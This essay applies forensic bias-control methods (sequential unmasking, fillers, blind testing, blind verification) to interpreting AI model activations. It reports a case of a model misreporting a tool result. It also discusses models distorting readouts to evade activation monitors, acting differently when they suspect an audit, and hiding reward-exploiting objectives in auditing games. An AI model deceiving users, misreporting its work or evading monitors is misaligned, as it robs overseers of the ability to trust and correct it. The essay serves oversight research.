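Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested the order of information separately from the other parts of LSU-E. They asked 308 people, most with no experience in risk assessment, to judge how likely a rapist in a fictional case was to reoffend. Participants first filled in part of a standard risk scale, using facts such as the man's age and earlier convictions. They then learned the correct score, which put his risk below average, and said how far their own assessment would differ from it.

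Two of the three groups also read details that made the man seem more dangerous but that the scale does not use. One group read them before filling in the scale and the other afterwards. The percentages for correct use of the scale are calculated from the published results.

| When participants read the irrelevant details | Used the scale correctly | Departed from its score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 48% |
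| After filling in the scale | 77% | 72% |
| Before filling in the scale | 68% | 76% |

The irrelevant details had a clear effect, and nearly everyone who departed from the score rated the man as more dangerous. Delaying the details made almost no difference. With about a hundred people in each group, the results are compatible with a benefit of up to 16 percentage points or a harm of up to 8.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride responded that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant details, not just delay them. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule about what is irrelevant. They add that German law requires experts to assess the risk in each individual case. Interpreters are in a similar position, because they will eventually have to consider the model's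 behaviour and its statements about itself.

The critics also objected that participants learned the correct score, which would not happen in practice. This may have hidden a benefit of the delay. Among people who had not yet read the irrelevant details, 79% used the scale correctly, compared with 68% of those who had. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the longer text may have made the right facts harder to find. If the irrelevant details did cause it, the delay protected the judgement people made before reading them, but not the one they made afterwards. A report should therefore include both judgements, so readers can see what changed.

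Recording an early judgement carries risks too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which students acting as jurors tended to stick to their tentative verdicts. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) found that people can also overreact to new evidence. Participants, including legal professionals, rated a piece of information more extremely when they had just rated an opposing piece than when they had only read that piece. It is probably safer to record observations early and leave the verdict until the end.

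### Why don't more laboratories do this?

Over 80% of the DNA laboratories in *DNAmix 2021* had no system for filtering case information, so their analysts received everything at the start. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that a growing number of forensic laboratories use LSU, but few have published accounts of how they do it. There is therefore little evidence about whether LSU improves real casework.

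Cost is one obstacle, since a case manager's time is expensive and a small laboratory may have nobody to spare. Another is the fear of losing useful context. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* says that DNA scientists need to know some of the circumstances, such as whether a suspect had legitimate access to the premises, because finding someone's DNA in their own home means very little.

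Delaying relevant context can answer this objection. *Paediatric femur fractures* discusses radiologists who have to judge whether abuse could have broken a child's thigh bone. They need to know how the injury supposedly happened, because some explanations do not fit some fractures. But they could make a first assessment of the X-ray before they hear the explanation.

The procedures could also inspire more confidence than they deserve. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures against contextual bias. They count this as a benefit, but that holds only if the procedures work. Readers of a system card might similarly give a finding too much weight because the interpreter had followed a strict protocol.

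### A reading order for the 491 case

Cost should be a smaller problem in interpretability, because software could hide the later material until the interpreter submits a written judgement and could log every revision. Choosing the order is harder, as the 491 case illustrates.

When Anthropic's researchers began studying why Claude Opus 4.6 had misreported the tool's wrong result, they already knew that an audit had found a pattern of such misreporting. Nothing suggests that knowing this misled them, but it could have led someone else to expect deception.

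Under LSU-E, a colleague could act as case manager, choosing which tokens to examine and numbering them. The interpreter would then go through four stages:

1. Read the verbalizer's descriptions of the activations without seeing the transcript. Record the main themes, the token numbers where each one appears, and a level of confidence.
2. Read the input text, meaning the system prompt, the user's question and the tool's result. Mark each recorded claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to check.
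3. Read the model's reply.
4. Read anything the model wrote about its own answer, along with the audit's findings and colleagues' hypotheses.

The information might score as follows if rated in the same way as the forensic examples. These ratings are inferences, and nobody has tested the order.

| Stage | Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of activations | 3 | 4 | 1 |
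| 2 | Input text | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Model's reply | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Model's own account | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Colleagues' hypotheses | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The last stage is the easiest to justify. Colleagues' hypotheses have no effect on what the activations contain, so they are irrelevant to reading the descriptions. The model's own account is somewhat relevant to the final conclusion, but it is highly persuasive and can change with the wording of the question. If the interpreter reads that account last, it can't influence the earlier log entries, and the log will show any later change of mind.

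The reply comes after the input text because the reply is less relevant to checking the descriptions. Also, an interpreter who learns of a false statement to a user will immediately wonder about the motive, and may then see signs of one in an ambiguous description.

The criteria do not settle the order of the first two stages. One reason to read the input text first is that it is far more objective than the descriptions, which may be confabulated. Otgaar and colleagues found disagreement over a similar choice when they asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some favoured the recording as the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions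 would sway them.

In the 491 case, it seems better to read the descriptions first, because they are easier to misread than the text. Someone who knows that the tool returned a wrong number can find hints of it in many vague descriptions. The Mayfield examiners made a similar mistake when a clear print led them to see features in a murky one. Reading the descriptions first is less likely to distort how someone reads the text. If a description mentions a bank account and the text does not, the reader will not find one by rereading the text.

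This order seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' advice to show interpreters the evidence before the explanations. But they studied the features of a sparse autoencoder, where the example passages are the evidence and the label is someone else's conclusion about them. Dror similarly recommends that jurors listen to a recording before reading its transcript. An interpreter of activations, however, has to start with a readout. If there is a choice, the interpreter should probably see a list of words from the Jacobian lens before a verbalizer's prose, because the list suggests less of a story.

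The staged order might have strengthened one piece of evidence in the 491 case. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not before it, which supported the innocent explanation. If an interpreter had recorded where those mentions began without yet knowing where the answer was, nobody could suspect that knowing it had influenced the reading.

However, the separation would not be perfect. One description said the assistant was about to complete a deceptive response, which reveals a good deal about the reply. Forensic evidence can have the same problem. In an example from Dror and colleagues, the meaning of handwritten words can bias an examiner who only needs to study the letters.

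### Why delay the input text instead of withholding it?

An interpreter who never saw the input text would not be influenced by the expectations the text creates, but could not catch most confabulations. The verbalizer that placed a Cornell event at two other universities wrote a plausible description, and only the original text showed that it was wrong.

The text can also change what an accurate readout means. One example is the word "hiding", which the Jacobian lens listed after a system prompt had described tool calls as private. Let E be the appearance of "hiding", A the proposition that the model does not intend to mislead anyone, and C the privacy wording. If the wording can produce the word by itself, then

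p(E | A, C) > p(E | A)

This makes the wording relevant by the definition Thompson uses. An interpreter who doesn't know about it will overestimate how strongly "hiding" points to deception.

But the limits on revisions would need to change. Dror and colleagues suggest that a laboratory might let examiners add features after seeing the suspect's sample but not delete any. For a verbalizer's descriptions, the opposite rule makes more sense. Interpreters should be free to mark any claim that the text contradicts, because the main purpose of reading the text is to reject false claims. A theme they notice only after reading the text deserves more suspicion, because the text may have suggested it. They should also check every claim, including those that fit their favourite explanation.

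Claims about the model's intentions should stay marked as impossible to check until another method, such as intervening on the activations, provides evidence about them.

### Preregistration

LSU fixes one judgement before the next piece of evidence arrives. Preregistration applies the same idea to a whole study. Before collecting data, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analyses. They can still run unplanned analyses, but they have to report them as exploratory.

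Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that AI research especially needs preregistration, because another run often takes only seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just been shown, a bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have reported either effect, or no effect, by choosing which combinations to publish.

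Interpretability researchers have similar freedom to choose the layer, the tokens and the tool. Suppose one irrelevant description in fifty could pass for a hint of deception. Someone who searches fifty unrelated descriptions for such a hint has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Naming the theme and the token in advance reduces the chance to 2%.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how a small language model learns and then loses a grammatical rule. The model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", but later went back to "he", the more common pronoun in its training text, even though that text still contained examples of the rule. Before seeing the relevant results, they registered 42 predictions about when such rules survive, what happens when they disappear, and whether changing the training text can destroy or restore them.

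Of these predictions, 22 succeeded and 12 failed. The other eight could not be scored because a measurement or an edit to the training text failed its validity checks. For seven groups of predictions, the researchers had also named results that would count against their hypotheses, and two of those results occurred. One came from their attempt to restore the lost rule by adding examples of it. No run recovered the rule in a way that passed the controls, even with three times the density of examples that had preserved the rule in another set of texts.

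The researchers got 22 of 34 scoreable predictions right. The misses don't make this a poor study, because readers can see that the researchers were good at predicting what would destroy a rule and much worse at predicting how many examples it needs to survive. Both ranking predictions from their theory of that boundary failed, partly because their registered counting method missed many examples in web text. A simpler count seemed to fit better afterwards, but they left the question open for a replication. Without preregistration, they could have presented the simpler count as their original theory.

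The example is less useful for work on activations. Its main measure of the model's internals compares the probabilities the model gives to "she" and "he", which are outputs. The analyses of the model's internal components were exploratory. The model also has only 11.5 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot.

Preregistration would not have suited the early investigation of the 491 case, because the researchers found the likely explanation by following up an unexpected result. But it would suit the next step. For example, before rerunning the transcript without the privacy wording, researchers could register the prediction that "hiding" will disappear from the lens.

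### What can't a fixed order fix?

Showing an interpreter evidence in a fixed order can protect their early judgements from expectations and from the model's persuasive words. In signal detection terms, it helps keep the decision threshold steady and prevents the loss of sensitivity (d′) that occurs when someone sees imaginary features in ambiguous evidence. But it can't restore information missing from the activations or correct misleading activations.

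LSU-E could make this problem worse. Forensic examiners start with the crime-scene evidence because nobody's theory of the case has influenced it yet. The interpreter starts with readouts of activations, which the target model produces. If the model could change those activations to mislead, the interpreter would record a false impression first and might then interpret the remaining evidence to fit it. Preregistration has the same weakness, because a misleading readout can confirm a prediction that researchers made in good faith.

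The models tested so far show little ability to remove a concept from their activations, so this is currently a smaller danger than expectation or confabulation. But changing the reading order would not show interpreters if the danger grew. They would need to test their methods on cases where they already know the answer.

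## Do decoys and known-answer tests carry over?

Even if a forensic laboratory hides a suspect's confession from its examiners, it still has to test them on samples whose source it knows to learn how often they are wrong. It can place these samples beside the suspect's as decoys or submit them disguised as a separate case. Interpretability researchers have used similar controls to test their tools, but hardly ever to test the people who read the results.

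### How do fillers expose errors?

In an ordinary comparison, an examiner knows that the print they are comparing with the crime-scene mark is the suspect's. The filler-control method adds prints from people who could not have left the mark, much as a police line-up places a suspect among volunteers. The examiner must then decide which print, if any, matches the mark, without knowing which one is the suspect's.

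A confession may still lead the examiner to expect a match, but it does not reveal which print to choose. The fillers also expose errors, because an examiner who chooses one has made a mistake. In an ordinary comparison, a false match to an innocent suspect looks like a correct match, so the laboratory may never learn of the error.

Suppose that a laboratory uses five fillers in 1,000 cases with innocent suspects, and its examiners choose a filler in 30 of them. If a mistaken examiner is equally likely to choose any of the six prints, then

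false matches to the suspect ≈ filler choices / number of fillers = 30 / 5 = 6

The laboratory could not identify these six suspects, but it would know that its examiners falsely match about 0.6% of innocent suspects. Because this estimate is based on only 30 filler choices, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that the suspect's print resembles the mark no more than the fillers do. That would have been false in the Mayfield case, because the database search had selected his print for its similarity to the mark. His print would have stood out beside five chosen at random, and examiners could have matched him every time without ever choosing a filler. When a database search finds the suspect, the fillers need to be close non-matches too.

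### Do fillers make examiners less overconfident?

Examiners rarely learn about their mistakes, which may be one reason they are overconfident. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested whether fillers could reduce overconfidence by providing feedback. Their participants were 347 undergraduates and, in a second experiment, 105 forensic science students, only two of whom had worked as fingerprint examiners.

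Each person judged eight marks, four of which the suspect had left. Some saw only the suspect's print. Others saw it among three fillers that a fingerprint search system had picked as close non-matches, and they learned immediately if they chose a filler.

| | Undergraduates, no fillers | Undergraduates, fillers | Forensic students, no fillers | Forensic students, fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect left the mark: chose suspect | 68% | 38% | 67% | 45% |
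| Suspect left the mark: "no match" | 32% | 21% | 33% | 20% |
| Suspect innocent: chose suspect | 36% | 13% | 30% | 10% |
| Suspect innocent: chose a filler | – | 60% | – | 53% |
| Suspect innocent: "no match" | 64% | 27% | 70% | 37% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects by drawing false matches away from them. A match to the suspect became stronger evidence, and its likelihood ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.9 among undergraduates and from 2.2 to 4.6 among forensic students. But "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence, especially among undergraduates, where its ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.3. Participants also missed many more true matches.

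The feedback did not reduce overconfidence. Undergraduates who saw fillers were on average about 62% confident in their matches, by a calculation from the published results, but only 34% of those matches were right. Without fillers, they were about 66% confident and right 65% of the time. Rath and colleagues suggest that fillers make the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

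That comparison somewhat understates the method's value because it counts filler choices, which a laboratory would discard. Only matches to the suspect would reach a court, and 74% of those were correct with fillers, compared with 65% without. Among undergraduates' most confident matches to the suspect, 93% were correct with fillers and 75% without. The participants did not learn to be more cautious, but many of their confident mistakes fell on fillers and so would have been discarded.

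The filler arithmetic overestimated how often students would falsely match innocent suspects. For undergraduates, dividing the 60% rate of filler choices by the three fillers gives an estimate of 20%, but the actual rate was 13%. For forensic students, the estimate was 18% and the actual rate was 10%. The innocent suspects' prints may have looked less like the marks than the fillers did. The estimate would be further off in real casework, because examiners also choose fillers when the suspect is guilty, and the laboratory can't separate those cases from the ones with innocent suspects.

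Working examiners may respond differently, because they can answer "inconclusive", whereas participants in these experiments had to choose between a match and no match. Rath and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kukucka and colleagues in which fillers made examiners answer "inconclusive" more often. More inconclusive answers could protect innocent suspects, but could also leave more cases without a useful result.

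A possible compromise is to give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one whose answer the laboratory knows, without saying which is which. Each comparison would be no harder than usual. Rath and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody has tested it.

### What happens when a laboratory tests its examiners in secret?

Accredited laboratories have to test their staff, but the staff usually know when they are taking a test. In a 1977 national study, US laboratories had more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as casework than on announced tests.

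The Houston Forensic Science Center has disguised tests as real cases since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Quality staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a Houston address from a map and submit the evidence in the name of a police officer who has agreed to help. Volunteers on the laboratory's staff have their fingerprints in the local database under false names.

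By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these tests, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 of them. Some forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner recognised a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess, which helps it learn what gives the tests away.

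A perfect record on 901 tests is less impressive than it sounds, because an answer can be satisfactory without being correct. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or excluded items from the same gun, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the same-gun pairs and 74% of the different-gun pairs. The laboratory accepts this answer when the evidence is poor, and it had made some of the evidence poor on purpose, but the examiners still ruled out a match for only about a quarter of the pairs from different guns.

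The number of tests also limits what a perfect record can show. Even with no false matches among 143 pairs from different guns, the true false-match rate could be about 2%, or higher because many pairs came from the same case.

Secret tests can find weaknesses outside the examiner's own judgement. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) summarises results for 376 fingerprints in 144 Houston test cases. The examiners made no false matches, and they missed only two matches when the database search had returned the right person. Yet 41% of the prints ended without a match even though their source was in the database. The weak step was the database search. Gardner and Neuman's *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (2021) reports that the true source appeared on the candidate list in only 41.7% of the searches that could have found it. A test that only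 gave examiners two prints to compare would have missed this problem.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it.

Minutes in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) packet record 4,078 blind cases over ten years and about 5,000 hours spent making the evidence, or around 75 minutes per case. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* points out that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find this hard to copy. Test material can also end up in real records. In an incident reviewed by the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two test profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database.

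### What would a line-up of readouts look like?

Nobody appears to have tested fillers on interpreters, so any design is an inference from the forensic work. In the 491 case, an interpreter could receive six sets of verbalizer descriptions. One set would come from the transcript in which the tool returned 492. The other five, the fillers, would come from runs in which the tool returned the correct 491, so the model had nothing to misreport. The interpreter would say which set, if any, showed a model knowingly misreporting a result. Interpreters who often chose a filler would learn how easily they see deception in ordinary descriptions.

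The fillers need to be plausible. Descriptions of activations from a cake recipe would not fool anyone, just as five random prints would not have protected Mayfield, and descriptions generated from random numbers would probably look odd too. Random numbers are more useful for testing the verbalizer itself. If it writes a fluent account of a model's motives from noise, the fluency of its accounts is not evidence that they are true.

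If interpreters respond to fillers as the students did, using fillers would make a finding of deception more trustworthy and a finding of innocence less so. But developers often want a finding of innocence before they release a model.

Another control is a reader who sees no activations. Language models given only the text have matched some verbalizers on factual questions, and the same comparison would work with people. One group would investigate a transcript alone, a second would also see the real readouts, and a third would see readouts from a different run. If the second group did better than the first, the readouts would have helped. If the third group became just as confident as the second, readouts would persuade people whether or not they were relevant. The random saliency maps in the study by Chu and colleagues served the same purpose as the third group's readouts.

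### Controls that overturned interpretability results

Researchers have used random controls for years to test the interpretability tools themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's parameters and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they revealed little about what the network had learned. A year later, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on labels assigned to words at random. Some probes learned these labels almost as well as real grammatical categories, so a high score could reflect the probe's own ability to memorise.

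The problem persists with newer methods. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who obtained plausible explanations of networks that had never been trained. Alam's own study shows how much a control can change a conclusion, and that a control can itself mislead.

The study examined a method for finding the attention heads responsible for social bias. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. The method prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counts an answer as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines to. It gives every head one score for unfair answers and another for fair ones, then switches off the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones.

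Alam suspected that the scores measured answer length, since picking a group takes a few words and declining takes more. To check, Alam scored the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The new scores were strongly negatively correlated with the bias scores, at −0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Four further checks also supported the length explanation.

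But the length explanation was wrong. Alam asked the same 60 questions with instructions to answer either briefly or in detail, which separated length from fairness. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Across all the answers, the wording of the prompt explained 64%. Alam reports having wrongly predicted that length would be the better explanation.

This did not confirm the bias explanation either. Being unfair went together with naming a group in 59 of the 60 brief answers, so the scores could reflect one or the other.

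Alam ran a more direct test by switching off the selected heads and comparing the results with those for ten random sets from the same layers. None of the selected sets reduced unfair answers. The random sets gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, so comparing the method with just one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. In one run, unfairness seemed to fall by 13 percentage points, but the intervention had damaged the model's writing without making it fairer, and 31% of the output could not be classified as fair or unfair.

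A failure to find an effect means little unless the experiment could have found one, so Alam also switched off heads that scored highly only on fair answers. The model reliably stopped declining to choose. This check was useful because in an early run the code for switching off heads had disconnected without warning, and the results looked just as they would if the heads had no effect.

Such checks may be uncommon. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none included a test that could have falsified its causal claims. Three had partial checks and seven had none. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field.

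Lin and Liu also describe two corrections to earlier work. In one, Makelov and colleagues changed a model's activations along the direction that seemed to carry a concept, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But changing them along a perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the first result did not show that the original direction was the right one. In the other, Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of the larger one's features. The features an interpreter sees therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's size.

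### Could developers test interpreters in secret?

AuditBench shows that researchers can plant hidden behaviours in models and measure how often an investigator finds them. In a test closer to Houston's, researchers would mix such models into an interpretability team's ordinary work without telling the team. People who know something is there will keep looking until they find it, but they may search less hard when they don't know. The mix should also include models with nothing planted. Otherwise, a team that always reported a hidden motive would seem to do well.

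Tests would accumulate slowly if each one were a whole model. Houston aims for tests to make up about 5% of its casework. At that rate, a team that examined 40 models a year would get two tests a year. It would need to pass 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of planted behaviours, which would take about 30 years. There are far more individual transcripts than models, so planting transcripts would be quicker, but it would test only behaviours that show up in a single transcript.

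The difficulty of the tests matters as much as their number. The Houston laboratory's test fingerprints were spread fairly evenly between good, middling and poor. Clear prints were more than twice as likely as the worst ones to lead to a correct conclusion, so a laboratory that planted only clear prints would overestimate its accuracy. Planted behaviours may likewise be easier to find than natural ones, and interpretability researchers have no accepted measure of how hard a hidden behaviour is to detect. A team's success rate on planted behaviours should therefore count as an optimistic estimate of its success rate on natural ones.

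The contaminated cocaine sample suggests another precaution. Training a model to have one hidden behaviour may give it others that nobody intended, so an interpreter who reports something unexpected may be right. Whoever scores the test should investigate such a report before marking it wrong.

In Houston, only the analyst could recognise a test, but a language model under study might recognise one too, which can change how it behaves. If a planted model behaved well because it suspected an audit, the interpreters would miss its bad behaviour, and nobody could tell from the score whether their methods or the test conditions were to blame.

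Fillers have a similar limitation. They can expose an interpreter who sees deception everywhere, but not a distortion that affects the real readout and the fillers alike. If a model changed its activations whenever it expected someone to read them, all six sets of descriptions in a line-up could look equally innocent. The interpreter would choose none of them, and no one would notice the error.

To measure how well interpreters cope with manipulation, a study would need a target model known to distort its own readouts, and interpreters who do not know that it does. Researchers have trained models to evade activation monitors, so such a model is possible. No published study appears to have given interpreters one without warning them.

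## Do independent examiners and blind audits carry over?

Known-answer tests measure how often a laboratory's examiners make mistakes, but they don't show which real cases contain mistakes. To catch those, laboratories have a second examiner repeat the work. This is verification, the last step of ACE-V, and it did not prevent the Mayfield error.

In ordinary verification, the second examiner can see the first examiner's notes and conclusion, which blind verification hides. According to Hundl and colleagues, managers in the Houston laboratory's firearms section choose the cases for blind verification, and the section manager records both conclusions before the two examiners discuss them. Neuman and colleagues report that the section introduced the procedure in November 2015 and applied it to only one case a month.

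### How does bias pass from one person to the next?

Dror describes two ways a bias can spread through an investigation. In one, a **bias cascade**, the same biasing information reaches several people in turn. For example, police may tell a crime scene investigator that a death was a homicide, and then tell the pathologist the same thing before the autopsy. If the death was really a suicide, the investigator may not collect the evidence that would have shown it, and the pathologist may misinterpret the injuries. Their reports would then agree only because both had heard the same story.

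In a **bias snowball**, each person affected adds a bias of their own. Suppose a DNA examiner hears that a witness has identified the suspect, and so leans towards a match. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA result, which together make guilt seem even more likely. The court may treat all three as independent evidence, although the witness influenced the other two.

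A series of imperfect checks should stop most errors, because an error has to get past every one, but Dror points out that this works only if the checks are independent. In ordinary verification, the second examiner receives whatever misled the first, along with the first examiner's answer. In April 2024, an Oregon court accepted this reasoning and barred the prosecution from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had already known them.

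A similar cascade could happen in interpretability. One tool's account of the 491 case became part of the answer key for testing another. If developers then tuned a third tool to agree with the second, a mistake in the original account could look like a finding that three tools support.

### What changes when the second examiner is blind?

The most direct comparison comes from real casework, reported in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*. Two examiners each proposed a conclusion about the strength of the evidence. They disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner was blind to the first's conclusion, and on 12.5% when the second examiner knew it. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times as high with blinding.

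If the two sets of cases were similar, then in about 30 of every 100 cases, informed examiners agreed with a conclusion they would have questioned had they not seen it. The odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were also about 2.5 times as high when it came from a higher-status examiner. A junior examiner may give way once discussion starts, which is a good reason to record both conclusions beforehand, as the Houston laboratory does.

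Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, note that this is the only study of verification in firearms work, and that nobody knew the true answers in its cases. The study therefore cannot show how many of the extra disagreements exposed a mistake. Some may have been between two defensible descriptions of the same evidence.

Knowing the first conclusion does not always make examiners agree with it. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, asked 43 fingerprint experts to judge the same six pairs of prints. One group saw a worksheet that supposedly came from an internationally recognised expert, another saw conclusions from an ordinary trained examiner, and a third saw only the prints. The context made the experts more reluctant to declare a match. It affected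 86 medical students more strongly, and they made 46 errors compared with the experts' four. The experts may have suspected a trick, which examiners would be less likely to do in casework.

Scurich and Albright nevertheless call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective", because it creates the impression that several people reached the same conclusion independently. One of their examples comes from a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners compared four bullets with a reference bullet. None of the four came from the same gun as the reference. On the three difficult comparisons, examiners declared a false match about 19% of the time. A colleague had checked one of these examiners' work, knowing the examiner's conclusion, and agreed without further discussion.

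In a Rhode Island case, three examiners matched two cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American says they focused on a few marks that lined up and overlooked a difference in the marks' basic shape. It argues that non-blind verification then made the problem worse.

Blinding would probably have helped in Rhode Island, but it might have helped less in the proficiency test. Some test-takers had assumed that at least one bullet had to match, and a blind verifier who assumed the same could have made the same mistake independently. Using fillers during verification might help. In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, limiting fingerprint line-ups to the verification step still reduced incorrect matches, although the participants were novices.

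### How much does a second examiner help?

The value of a second examiner depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. Suppose that each misses a proportion q of problems, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that one person's misses reveal nothing about the other's and 1 means that the two always miss the same problems. The proportion that both miss is

P(both miss) = q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

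If each examiner misses 20% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the second examiner catches 80% of the first one's misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so the second examiner catches only 40% of the first one's misses.

Ulery and colleagues provide a real estimate for fingerprints. The examiners they retested had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs in the original test. When one examiner made this error on a pair, another would have repeated it about 19% of the time. If a blind verifier checked every exclusion, both examiners would still wrongly exclude about 1.7% of matching pairs, compared with about 0.8% if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the correlation is about 0.11.

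That is encouraging for blind verification, but it is an estimate from separate answers on a test, not a trial of verification. It also counts an "inconclusive" answer from the verifier as catching the error. False matches were even less of a problem, because the original test had only six and no two examiners made the same one.

Checking one's own work is less effective than having a second examiner check it. The examiners repeated about 30% of their own false exclusions after several months, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Running the same AI investigator twice is more like asking one examiner to look again than like asking a second examiner, though how closely the comparison holds is unknown.

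### Can blinding remove shared errors?

Blinding prevents one examiner from influencing another, but both can still make the same mistake if the evidence is misleading. For example, two interpreters who separately read the same confabulated description of an activation may reach the same false conclusion.

Suppose that one problem in nine produces readouts that mislead every interpreter, and that each interpreter independently misses 10% of the rest. Each interpreter then misses 20% of all problems, and any two both miss 12%, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what happens as more interpreters join.

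| Number of interpreters | All miss the problem, if errors are independent | All miss the problem, if one in nine misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

In this example, adding more readers of the same evidence after the second interpreter achieves almost nothing, while adding a different kind of test reduces missed problems far more. Suppose the team adds a behavioural test that also misses 20% of problems, but for unrelated reasons. The proportion of problems that escape both interpreters and the test is then 12% × 0.2 = 2.4%, compared with 11.2% if the team adds a third interpreter instead.

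The Mayfield case followed this pattern. The two prints were so alike that blind verifiers might have made the same mistake. The Spanish police did reach a different conclusion, but new evidence, the prints of the true source, finally overturned the identification.

Laboratories normally require both examiners to agree before they report a match, so verification reduces false matches. In a safety audit, more checks mean more false alarms, because auditors are likely to follow up a concern raised by any one check. If two interpreters and a behavioural test each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, independently of one another, about 14% of harmless models will be flagged at least once. A single alarm should therefore lead to further investigation before auditors conclude that a model is harmful.

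### Where could a second kind of evidence come from?

For interpretability, the obvious candidates are training data, behavioural tests and interventions on the model. They are not equally independent of the readouts.

Training data is probably the most independent source of evidence, because the target model cannot change it afterwards. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers found training examples in which someone had translated only the prompt. But a large collection of text contains examples of almost anything. An interpreter who already believes in a cause because of the readout can search for examples of it and will often find them, so the search would not be independent of the readout. It would be better to have someone who has not seen the readout count such examples, and to compare the count with that for a language the model did not slip into.

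Behavioural tests don't use the verbalizer, but they still depend on the target model, which may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Whoever reruns the 491 case without the privacy wording should record what changed before hearing how anyone interpreted the activations.

Interventions vary the most in how independent they are of the tool being checked. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in a model's answer, and someone who has never used the Jacobian lens can see that result. However, researchers often use a readout to decide what to change. Editing a natural language autoencoder's description uses the same tool for the reading and the check, so a mistake in the tool could affect both.

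Dror recommends that people form a hypothesis from their own evidence before they hear anyone else's, and that investigators keep several explanations open. In the 491 case, one person would get the descriptions, another the behavioural tests and a third the training data, and each would write down possible explanations before they met. This design is an inference from forensic practice, and nobody appears to have compared it with having the same three people work together from the start.

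### Can teams find a secret they have not been told?

Investigators in auditing games are blind in a different way. They may share everything with each other, but they do not know what the model's builders have hidden in it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to investigate it.

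Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. This fits the argument for using several kinds of evidence. But with only one restricted team, the difference may have come from skill or luck. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among the four teams would fall on the restricted team a quarter of the time.

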